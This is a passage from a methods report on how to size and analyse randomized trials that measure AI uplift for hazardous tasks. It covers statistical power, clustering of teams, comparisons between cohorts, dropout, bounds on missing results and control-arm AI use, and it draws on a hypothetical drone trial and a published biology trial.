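Stricter tests also need more people. A two-sided 5% test, which could also detect worse performance with AI, would have raised the planned 75 people per arm to 92. Such a test is worth using in a trial of robotics engineers, since AI has slowed down skilled programmers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because early studies in a young field can set bad precedents. A two-sided test at that threshold would have required 147 people per arm.

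### What a null result can rule out

After their trial, Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, given the success rate they observed in the control group. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times out of three.

Suppose someone thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to have no effect or to double the odds. A non-significant result has about a 95% chance if AI has no effect and a 64% chance if it doubles the odds. Seeing one should therefore raise their probability of no effect only from 50% to about 60%. If the alternative were tripled odds, the probability would rise to about 78%.

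A confidence interval is more useful for a safety decision because its upper limit shows the largest uplift consistent with the data. In the biology trial, the 95% interval for the core tasks ran from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. This could give some reassurance to a company that would act only on an uplift of 10 points, but not to one that would act on 5.

A low upper limit can also mislead if the task was too hard. If nobody in either arm had succeeded, the upper limit for uplift would have been just under 5 points, and the result would have looked even safer. But that limit would apply only to that task and amount of time. If real threat actors had longer, or could choose an easier design, the uplift could be much larger. As one researcher told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one pathway to harm does not rule out uplift on the others.

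Researchers who mainly want to rule out a large uplift can choose their sample size for that purpose. Suppose 30% of people succeed with or without AI. A trial would need about 360 people per arm to have a 90% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the uplift is below 10 percentage points. Ruling out an uplift of 20 points would take about 90 per arm. The people who will use the result should choose this limit before the trial starts, because afterward they may be tempted to choose one that the result meets.

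### Why small studies exaggerate

When a small study does find a significant effect, it can greatly overstate the effect's size. Suppose AI raises success from 30% to 40%, and a trial has 20 people in each arm. If six people in the control arm succeed, as expected, at least 13 in the AI arm must succeed for a one-sided exact test to reach significance. The measured difference would then be at least 35 percentage points, when the true effect is 10.

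*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) simulates studies with only 10% power. The statistically significant estimates average more than three times the true effect.

The exaggeration can carry over into later research. A team that reads the small trial above might plan its own study to detect an uplift of 35 points and recruit far too few people to detect one of 10. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. If the true effect in a drone trial were half the published estimate, detecting it would take about four times as many people as the estimate implied.

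Testing many outcomes makes false alarms more likely. A drone trial that ran five independent tests at the 5% level would have about a 23% chance of at least one significant result even if AI had no effect. Researchers should therefore name one main outcome in advance and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

### Teams count as fewer people

Anthropic's robot-dog experiment had eight participants but only one team per arm. If Claude had made no difference, the team with Claude would still have had a 50% chance of finishing first. Random assignment alone therefore can't give a p-value (the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI has no effect) below 0.5. Anthropic randomly assigned individuals to the two teams, but this doesn't lower the limit because nobody knows how the other possible teams would have performed.

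With three teams in each arm, there are 20 ways to choose which teams get AI, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With four in each arm, there are 70 ways, and the lowest is about 0.014. A study can reach these minimums only if every team with AI does better than every team without it.

If each team member has a separate score, researchers can use more of the information, but teammates' results still tend to be alike. They hear the same ideas and make the same mistakes. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of people by the design effect:

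design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of people in each team, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in people's results that comes from differences between teams. It is 0 if teammates' results are no more alike than those of people in different teams, and 1 if everyone in a team gets the same result.

For teams of four with an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9. A trial that needed 75 individuals per arm would then need about 143, which rounds up to 36 teams. If each team builds one drone and all four members receive its score, the ICC is 1 and the design effect is 4, so the trial would need 75 teams, or 300 people, per arm.

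The same formula applies when researchers assign whole clubs or classes to one arm to stop members from sharing AI-written code. A small ICC matters more in large groups. With ten people from each club, an ICC of 0.1 also gives a design effect of 1.9. Recruiting a few people from each of many clubs is therefore better than recruiting many people from each of a few clubs.

There seems to be no published ICC for drone-building teams. With teams of four, a trial would need 1.3 times as many people if the ICC were 0.1, and 2.5 times as many if it were 0.5. A pilot with a handful of teams could not narrow that range much, so researchers should plan for a high value. They should report the ICC they find, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends, so that others can plan later trials better.

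### The cost of comparing cohorts

A trial may also need to show that AI helps one cohort more than another. Measuring this difference as precisely as the average effect takes about four times as many people in total, as it does when comparing more and less experienced participants. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, detecting it takes about 16 times as many people, because halving an effect quadruples the sample needed.

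The table uses Gelman's three examples, with novices and engineers as the two equal cohorts. It assumes that results vary by the same amount in each cohort and that 150 people are enough to detect an average uplift of 20 percentage points, which is close to the biology trial's plan.

| Uplift for novices | Uplift for engineers | Difference | Total people needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
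| 25 points | 15 points | 10 points | 2,400 |
| 30 points | 10 points | 20 points | 600 |
| 40 points | None | 40 points | 150 |

A trial with 80% power to detect the average uplift in the first row would have only about 10% power to detect the difference. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same pattern in a table of sample sizes for detecting differences between effects. The total number of people needed rises from 664 for a difference of 0.6 standard deviations to 2,656 for 0.3 and 10,624 for 0.15.

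The last row of the table above is more encouraging, because a trial of ordinary size could detect the difference if AI helps novices a lot and engineers hardly at all. AI might also help novices and slow engineers down, which *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction*, a guide to sample-size calculations, would call a reversed effect. Comparisons between very different cohorts are therefore the most likely to detect a difference in how much AI helps, while a comparison between hobbyists and engineering students on the same software task could easily need thousands of people.

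Adding a second cohort to a finished study also requires many more participants. Suppose a trial of 100 novices was just large enough to detect their uplift, and researchers now want to show that the uplift is 70% smaller among engineers. Based on calculations from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the new study would need 800 people across both cohorts.

Data Colada also warns against the common mistake of concluding that two groups differ because one result is significant and the other is not. Suppose the estimated uplift is 20 points for novices and 12 for engineers, each with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 9 points. Only the novices' result is significant, but the estimated difference between the groups is 8 points with a standard error of nearly 13, so the true difference could easily be zero.

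If a study only reports each cohort's uplift, without testing whether the cohorts differ, each cohort needs as many people as a separate trial. Four cohorts of 150 would take 600 people.

### Getting more information from each participant

Pilot studies help researchers avoid tasks that almost everyone fails, but only if the studies are large and realistic enough. When planning the biology trial, researchers assumed that 58.5% of the control arm would succeed at molecular cloning and 42% at virus production, but the actual rates were about 18% and 12%. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need larger pilot studies or more time for participants to finish.

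If 4 of 20 people in a pilot study of drone building succeeded without AI, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 42%. Assuming AI triples the odds of success, the full trial would need about 129 people per arm if the true rate is 8% and 59 if it is 42%. Hickey and colleagues advise planning for the largest number when in doubt, but it may be cheaper to adjust the task and run a second pilot study. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggests first running AI agents as mock participants, which could quickly expose broken instructions or loopholes in the scoring. Agents can't replace people in pilot studies, though, because they may approach the task quite differently.

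Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of participants needed much further, because it also uses the results of people who never finish. Suppose a drone trial has six levels, from not starting to completing a flight. Without AI, 6.6% of people reach the top level and the rest are spread evenly over the other five. If AI raised the odds of getting past each level by the same factor, enough to double the share who finish, the trial would need about 90 people per arm to detect the effect by comparing levels, rather than 349 by comparing completed flights.

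Measuring time also made uplift easier to detect in the biology trial. In cell culture, the difference in success rates narrowly missed significance, but the AI arm's six-day lead had a 95% interval of 1 to 11 days, which excludes zero.

Early progress may never lead to a working drone, so the average score could rise even if no more drones flew. In the biology trial's cloning task, more people in the AI arm reached each step except the last. Researchers should fix the score levels in advance, base them on things an assessor can check, and report both the score and how many people finished.

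Giving each person several tasks also reduces the number of participants needed. If each participant attempts four similar tasks and one person's results correlate at 0.3, the design effect is again 1.9, but each person supplies four results, so the trial needs 1.9 / 4, or just under half, as many people as a trial with one task. Each extra task reduces the sample by less than the one before, and at this correlation the total reduction can't exceed 70%. More tasks also take more time, and people may learn from one task how to do the next.

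Researchers can combine different tasks in a pooled model, as Hong and colleagues did. Their model allows for differences in participants' skill and tasks' difficulty. It estimates an effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards one another, so the estimate for a task with few successes is based partly on data from the other tasks.

For the core tasks, the raw data suggested that AI multiplied the success rate by 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The pooled model gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Pooling made the estimate much more precise and changed it from a small harm to a small benefit, because most of the other results favoured AI. Pooling is reasonable if AI helps with all the tasks in similar ways. It would work poorly for a drone trial in which AI writes good software but gives bad wiring advice, because it would make the software effect look smaller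 and the wiring effect look larger. The pooled analysis is also weaker evidence than one planned in advance, because the researchers added it after seeing the results.

### Paying for a larger trial

The biology trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that average, the 698 people needed to detect a doubling from 6.6% would cost $8.7 million. The real figure would be lower, because much of a trial's cost, such as designing the tasks, doesn't rise with the number of participants. But even if $1 million of the original cost were fixed, the larger trial would cost about $5.1 million. A drone trial could be much cheaper if it lasted days instead of weeks and didn't need a biology laboratory.

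Few uplift studies have been that large. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, but the median was 110 and only three had more than 1,000. A trial of 110 people, split into two arms of 55, has 90% power only if AI raises the success rate from 30% to at least about 57%, or from 6.6% to at least about 27%. A study of typical size will therefore often miss a moderate uplift.

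Partial-progress scoring is probably the best value of these remedies, because it takes more of the assessors' time but needs no extra participants. In the six-level example, it would reduce the trial from 698 people to about 180, which would cost around $2.2 million at the biology trial's average cost per participant. A human pilot costs more, but still much less than a full trial in which almost everyone fails.

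If the budget still can't cover enough people, Hickey and colleagues suggest sharing the work with other centres or recruiting a more uniform group, whose results vary less. They add that some methodologists accept a trial that is too small on its own, provided the researchers report it openly and others can combine it with similar trials. For drone building, several universities could run the same task with the same parts, scoring rules and AI model. They would have to run it at about the same time, because combining this year's trial with next year's would average the effects of two quite different AI systems.

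## How does dropout change what a study can detect?

A trial that needs results from 150 people has to recruit more than 150, because some will leave before the end. Extra recruits replace the missing results, but they can't correct a bias in who left. The harm from each dropout depends on when and why the person left.

People who decline to take part before random assignment never enter either arm, so the comparison between the arms stays fair, but the result describes a narrower population. METR's programmers who refused to work without AI are an example.

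Some participants leave after random assignment, which researchers call attrition. Attrition makes the study's estimate less precise because fewer results remain, and it biases the comparison if the two arms lose different kinds of people.

Participants may also finish the trial without following the rules of their assigned arm, for instance by using a chatbot in the control arm. Their results stay in the data, but the arms become more alike, so the measured uplift understates the effect of using AI.

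The table predicts which loss threatens each cohort most. The predictions are reasoning, since nobody has published dropout figures for a drone-building trial.

| Cohort | Most likely loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Leaving after assignment, especially from the control arm | Weeks of repeated failure with nobody to ask |
| Hobbyist FPV builders | Breaking the rules | They have tools at home and friends who can help |
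| Engineering students | Leaving around exams, and secret use of AI | Coursework competes for their time, and many use AI daily |
| Professional robotics engineers | Declining before assignment | They have little free time and may not want to work without AI |

Engineers who do join may also be hard to keep if a trial needs them more than once. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 158 professional software engineers, but only 95 (60%) took part in the follow-up survey, even though answering a survey is much less work than building a drone. Those who dropped out did not differ significantly from the rest in experience, role or four other traits.

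### How losses bias a comparison

If control participants leave because they find the tasks too hard, AI will probably look less useful, because the control arm will keep its more able members and its success rate will rise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives this same example but concludes that the departures would inflate the apparent effect of AI.

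Researchers can create the same bias themselves by excluding people who perform badly during the trial. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave one group an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems, then took it away and tested everyone on three more. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12, along with people who failed an attention check. This left 185 of the 191 people with AI but 120 of the 163 without it. People in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers, so the exclusions mostly removed weak participants from the control arm.

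On the final problems, the control arm solved 74% and the AI arm 57%. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they excluded people based on a short test that everyone took without AI. This removed similar shares of both arms (about 12% and 13%), and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. They also changed other details, so the new exclusion rule may not fully explain the smaller gap. A drone trial should likewise screen people with tests taken before assignment, and never by how far they get with the drone.

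### Two analyses of the biology trial

Hong and colleagues lost few participants for an eight-week trial. Participants completed the protocol if they attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or succeeded at all five tasks before the end. Of the 153 participants, 25 (16%) did not complete it because they left early or attended too few sessions. This included 13 of the 77 in the AI arm and 12 of the 76 in the control arm.

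The researchers' main analysis was intention-to-treat, which keeps everyone in their assigned arm whether or not they finished. They also ran a per-protocol analysis of only the 128 people who completed the protocol. For cell culture, only the per-protocol analysis gave a statistically significant result. The counts in the first row below follow from the published percentages.

| Analysis of cell culture | Success with AI | Success without AI | Difference | P-value |
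|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | About 14 points | 0.059 |
| People who completed the protocol | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | About 17 points | 0.025 |

In both analyses, the AI arm had 11 more successes than the control arm. The difference in success rates is larger in the second row because that analysis leaves out 25 people, 21 of whom had failed. The larger difference is therefore little reason to think that AI helped more than the main analysis suggests.

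Dropout can also bias the per-protocol comparison. Random assignment made the original arms of 77 and 76 alike on average, but people decided whether to keep attending after they knew their arm. For example, frustrated people might have left the control arm and bored people the AI arm. The 64 who remained in each arm could then differ in patience or ability, even though the arms are the same size.

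### How much could the missing results matter?

One way to judge the possible bias is to calculate the most extreme results the missing people could have produced. Suppose nobody knew how the 25 people who fell short would have done at cell culture if they had stayed.

The estimate of AI's effect is lowest if all 13 missing people in the AI arm would have failed and all 12 in the control arm would have succeeded. The success rates would then be 51 of 77 (66.2%) with AI and 52 of 76 (68.4%) without, a difference of −2.2 percentage points. The estimate is highest in the reverse case, where the rates would be 64 of 77 (83.1%) with AI and 40 of 76 (52.6%) without, a difference of +30.5 points.

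These worst-case bounds are 32.7 points apart, which is the sum of the two arms' dropout rates (16.9% and 15.8%). A trial ten times as large with the same dropout rates would have bounds just as far apart. The bounds don't account for chance, which adds uncertainty in a trial of this size.

Some of the missing results are known. Two people in each arm succeeded at cell culture despite falling short of the protocol. Counting those four successes narrows the range to between +0.4 and +27.9 points, so even a few results from people who leave can be useful.

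A less pessimistic method, called Lee bounds after the economist David Lee, estimates the effect only for people who would stay in either arm. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) used it in an experiment with 194 pairs of employees at the clothing company Gap. Every pair was asked to write a plan with help from Microsoft's Copilot. Half could work however they liked, and the other half had to follow a set procedure. Only 71 of the 97 pairs assigned to the procedure produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 unrestricted pairs. The documents written under the procedure scored 5.0 points lower on average, out of 22.

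Lee bounds assume that the procedure prevented some pairs from finishing and helped none to finish. If so, 22 of the 93 unrestricted pairs that finished would not have finished under the procedure. Nobody knows which 22, so the researchers tried both extremes. Removing the 22 best documents leaves a gap of 3.3 points, and removing the 22 worst leaves a gap of 7.0. The procedure looks harmful either way, but the pairs who followed it worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, and Lee bounds cannot correct for that.

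For cell culture in the biology trial, the same calculation gives a range of 16.4 to 17.7 points. The range is narrow because the two arms kept almost equal shares of their participants, so the method removes the equivalent of less than one person.

That precision depends on monotonicity, the assumption that being in one arm rather than the other affects everyone's decision to stay in the same direction (*Generalized Lee Bounds*, 2020). In a drone trial, AI might encourage some novices to continue and drive others away with bad wiring advice. If it kept ten people who would otherwise have quit and drove away another ten, the dropout rates would match, but different people would remain in each arm. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which the true effect is zero but the bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46. Researchers should therefore also report worst-case bounds,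 even though they are wider.

### When people break the rules

In the biology trial, four of the 76 people in the control arm admitted using AI, two of them once and two occasionally. Seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four did not change any of Hong and colleagues' conclusions.

Rule-breaking is harder to prevent online than on the laboratory's restricted laptops. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of its control group used AI anyway. The researchers found direct evidence for 6% and inferred the rest from sudden jumps in the length of people's text.

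An intention-to-treat analysis remains fair in such cases, but it measures the effect of giving people access to AI, which is smaller than the effect of using it. To estimate the effect of use, researchers can divide the measured uplift by the difference in AI use between the arms. In the online experiment, that difference was about 70 percentage points, so a measured uplift of 14 points would imply an uplift of 14 / 0.70, or 20 points, among people who would use AI if assigned to the AI arm but not otherwise. This calculation assumes that being in the AI arm affects results only through the use of AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using it to check the intention-to-treat result, not to replace it.

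In the biology trial, 75 of the 77 people in the AI arm used the models. The same adjustment would raise the cell culture estimate from about 14 points to about 15 or 16, depending on what the seven silent control participants did.

Rule-breaking also makes an effect harder to detect. If AI use differs between the groups by 70 percentage points instead of 100, the measured effect shrinks to 70% of its full size, and the trial needs about twice as many people (1 / 0.7² ≈ 2).

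Moving participants who break the rules to the other arm is a mistake. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a software experiment with 151 participants, moved one control participant who had used AI to the AI arm. One person probably made little difference. But people who secretly use AI may be unusually keen on it or unusually stuck, so moving many of them would make the arms differ in more than AI access.

Removing participants who used AI from the control arm causes the same problem, although some of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested it. A more useful suggestion from the interviews is to offer participants an amnesty after the trial, so they can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Researchers can use the answers to help estimate AI use while keeping everyone in their original arm.

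### When giving up is a result

If a study measures whether people manage to build a drone, a participant who gives up has failed to build one, and a threat actor who can't get the motors to turn may give up too. Worst-case bounds instead treat what anyone who drops out would have achieved as unknown.

Suppose a trial has 100 novices in each arm. Without AI, 40 give up in frustration and 30 of the other 60 build a working drone. With AI, only 10 give up and 45 of the other 90 succeed. The success rate among those who stayed is 50% in both arms, so a per-protocol analysis, which excludes dropouts, would find no uplift. Among all participants, the rate is 30% without AI and 45% with it, and the 15-point uplift comes from fewer people giving up.

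Some evidence suggests that AI affects persistence. In the fraction experiments, people were less likely to skip a problem while they had AI. After Liu and colleagues removed it without warning, people who had used it skipped 20% of the remaining problems, compared with 11% in the control arm. In the repeat experiment, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so they are weak evidence about a project that takes months. Still, a threat actor who loses an AI account halfway through might be more likely to give up than one who never had it.

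Some volunteers leave for outside reasons, such as illness or a new job, rather than because they gave up. They might otherwise have finished the drone, and a determined attacker might have put the project ahead of the job. Researchers should ask everyone who leaves why they left, and have someone who does not know which arm they were in sort the answers. The main analysis could count all leavers without a working drone as failures. A second analysis could treat the outcomes of those who left for outside reasons as unknown and report bounds.

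The number of people who give up is also worth reporting as a separate outcome. Farach and colleagues did something similar when they compared how many pairs produced a document. Pairs who followed the procedure had about one-eighth the odds of producing one, which a comparison of document quality would not have shown.

### Allowing for dropout

The number of extra people a trial should enrol depends on how the analysis handles those who drop out. Suppose the trial needs *n* people if nobody drops out, and a share *d* will drop out.

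If the analysis excludes them, enrolling *N* people produces *N*(1 − *d*) results. Setting this equal to *n* gives:

N = n / (1 − d)

If 16% of participants drop out, as in the biology trial, a study needs to enrol 1 / 0.84, or 1.19, times as many people as it would without dropout. A study that needs results from 150 people would have to enrol 180, with 90 in each arm.

If leavers stay in the analysis but AI makes no difference to their scores, the average effect shrinks to (1 − *d*) of its original size. The number of people needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, so for a continuous outcome, such as a score out of 100:

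N = n / (1 − d)²

With 16% dropout, a trial needs 1 / 0.84², or 1.42, times as many people, so the trial of 150 would need 214. The formula is approximate because it assumes that people who drop out don't change how widely the scores vary.

A study with a pass-or-fail outcome usually needs a smaller increase in sample size. If 16% of each arm dropped out and were counted as failures, the success rates that Hong and colleagues planned for would fall from 18.8% and 40.4% to 15.8% and 33.9%. The standard sample-size formula then gives about 96 people per arm instead of 75, an increase of 28%.

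Hong and colleagues' enrolment target of 160 allowed for only about 6% dropout, but dropout harmed their trial much less than the unexpected difficulty of the tasks did.

If researchers don't enrol extra people to make up for dropout, their study can reliably detect only larger effects. With 16% dropout, a trial designed to detect a 20-point difference in scores could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 points if it excluded the people who left, or about 24 points if it included them in the analysis. Enrolling extra people restores statistical power but does not reduce bias.

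### Keeping people in the trial

The AI studies below are only a rough guide to keeping participants, because none was designed to compare ways of doing so and they differ in many other respects.

Participants in the biology trial, who received hourly pay and a completion bonus, attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. This suggests that pay can keep novices coming for weeks, although nobody knows how many would have stayed without the bonus. Paying 150 people an extra $500 each would cost $75,000, about as much as adding six participants at the biology trial's average cost of about $12,400 each.

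As with course credit, the bonus should depend on attendance, not success. However, any completion bonus also keeps people building who would otherwise have given up, which hides a dropout rate that researchers may want to measure. To record who gives up and still assess them, researchers could let participants stop building whenever they want and pay them separately to return for the final assessment.

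Pay can also be used to get people who would refuse their assignment to do so before random assignment, when refusals do less harm. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 ChatGPT users, all of whom were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They asked one arm to give it up for two weeks and the control arm for one day, partly so that the arms would lose similar numbers of people. Two weeks after the experiment ended, 76% of the two-week arm answered a follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the control arm, so treating the arms similarly doesn't guarantee similar losses. A drone trial could make the control arm more attractive by promising its members access to the AI afterwards, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends on ethical grounds.

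Shorter trials often lose fewer people, but not always. Two studies of online conversations with AI, reported in *Just the Facts* (2026), each lost just under 3% of participants. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reported losses of about 1% in one online study and 8% to 12% in another. In the spoken conversation study in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 21% of the people who began did not finish, which the researchers attributed mostly to technical difficulties. At Gap, 37% of one arm and 55% of the other produced nothing in the last exercise of a one-day event, which are larger losses than the biology trial had over eight weeks.

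Faulty equipment and tired participants can affect dropout more than the length of the trial does. In one of the studies in *Just the Facts*, eight of the 26 people who dropped out had never received a message from the AI because the connection failed. Researchers running a drone trial should check every laptop and AI account before random assignment and keep spare parts, so that a broken motor doesn't end someone's participation. They should also avoid scheduling the most important task at the end of a long day.

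Letting people choose when they work might keep more professionals in the study, but it makes completion time harder to measure. In *Echoes of AI*, about half of the participants said they had not finished the task in one session without a break. The researchers had to email people to ask about their breaks, and discarded 11 completion times of more than 16 hours. Fixed sessions would avoid this problem, but some engineers would be unable to attend.

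Following up people who leave helps reduce bias as well as improve precision. If researchers could learn what half of the leavers in each arm would have achieved, the worst-case bounds in the biology example would be about 16 points apart instead of 33. A photograph of a leaver's half-built drone would show the last step they completed, though not what they would have achieved. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends exit interviews and a running count of losses in each arm, so that researchers notice a growing difference between arms while they can still act on it.

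Two members of the biology trial's AI arm withdrew within 48 hours, before using the models. A paid practice week before random assignment would let people who quit this early leave without affecting the comparison. Participants could solder practice boards and learn the safety rules while the researchers checked the equipment. But the practice week would also remove the least patient novices, so the result would describe a more persistent group. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described a similar trade-off, in which choosing participants who are likely to stay makes the sample smaller or less representative. A trial with a practice week should report how many people left during it and why.
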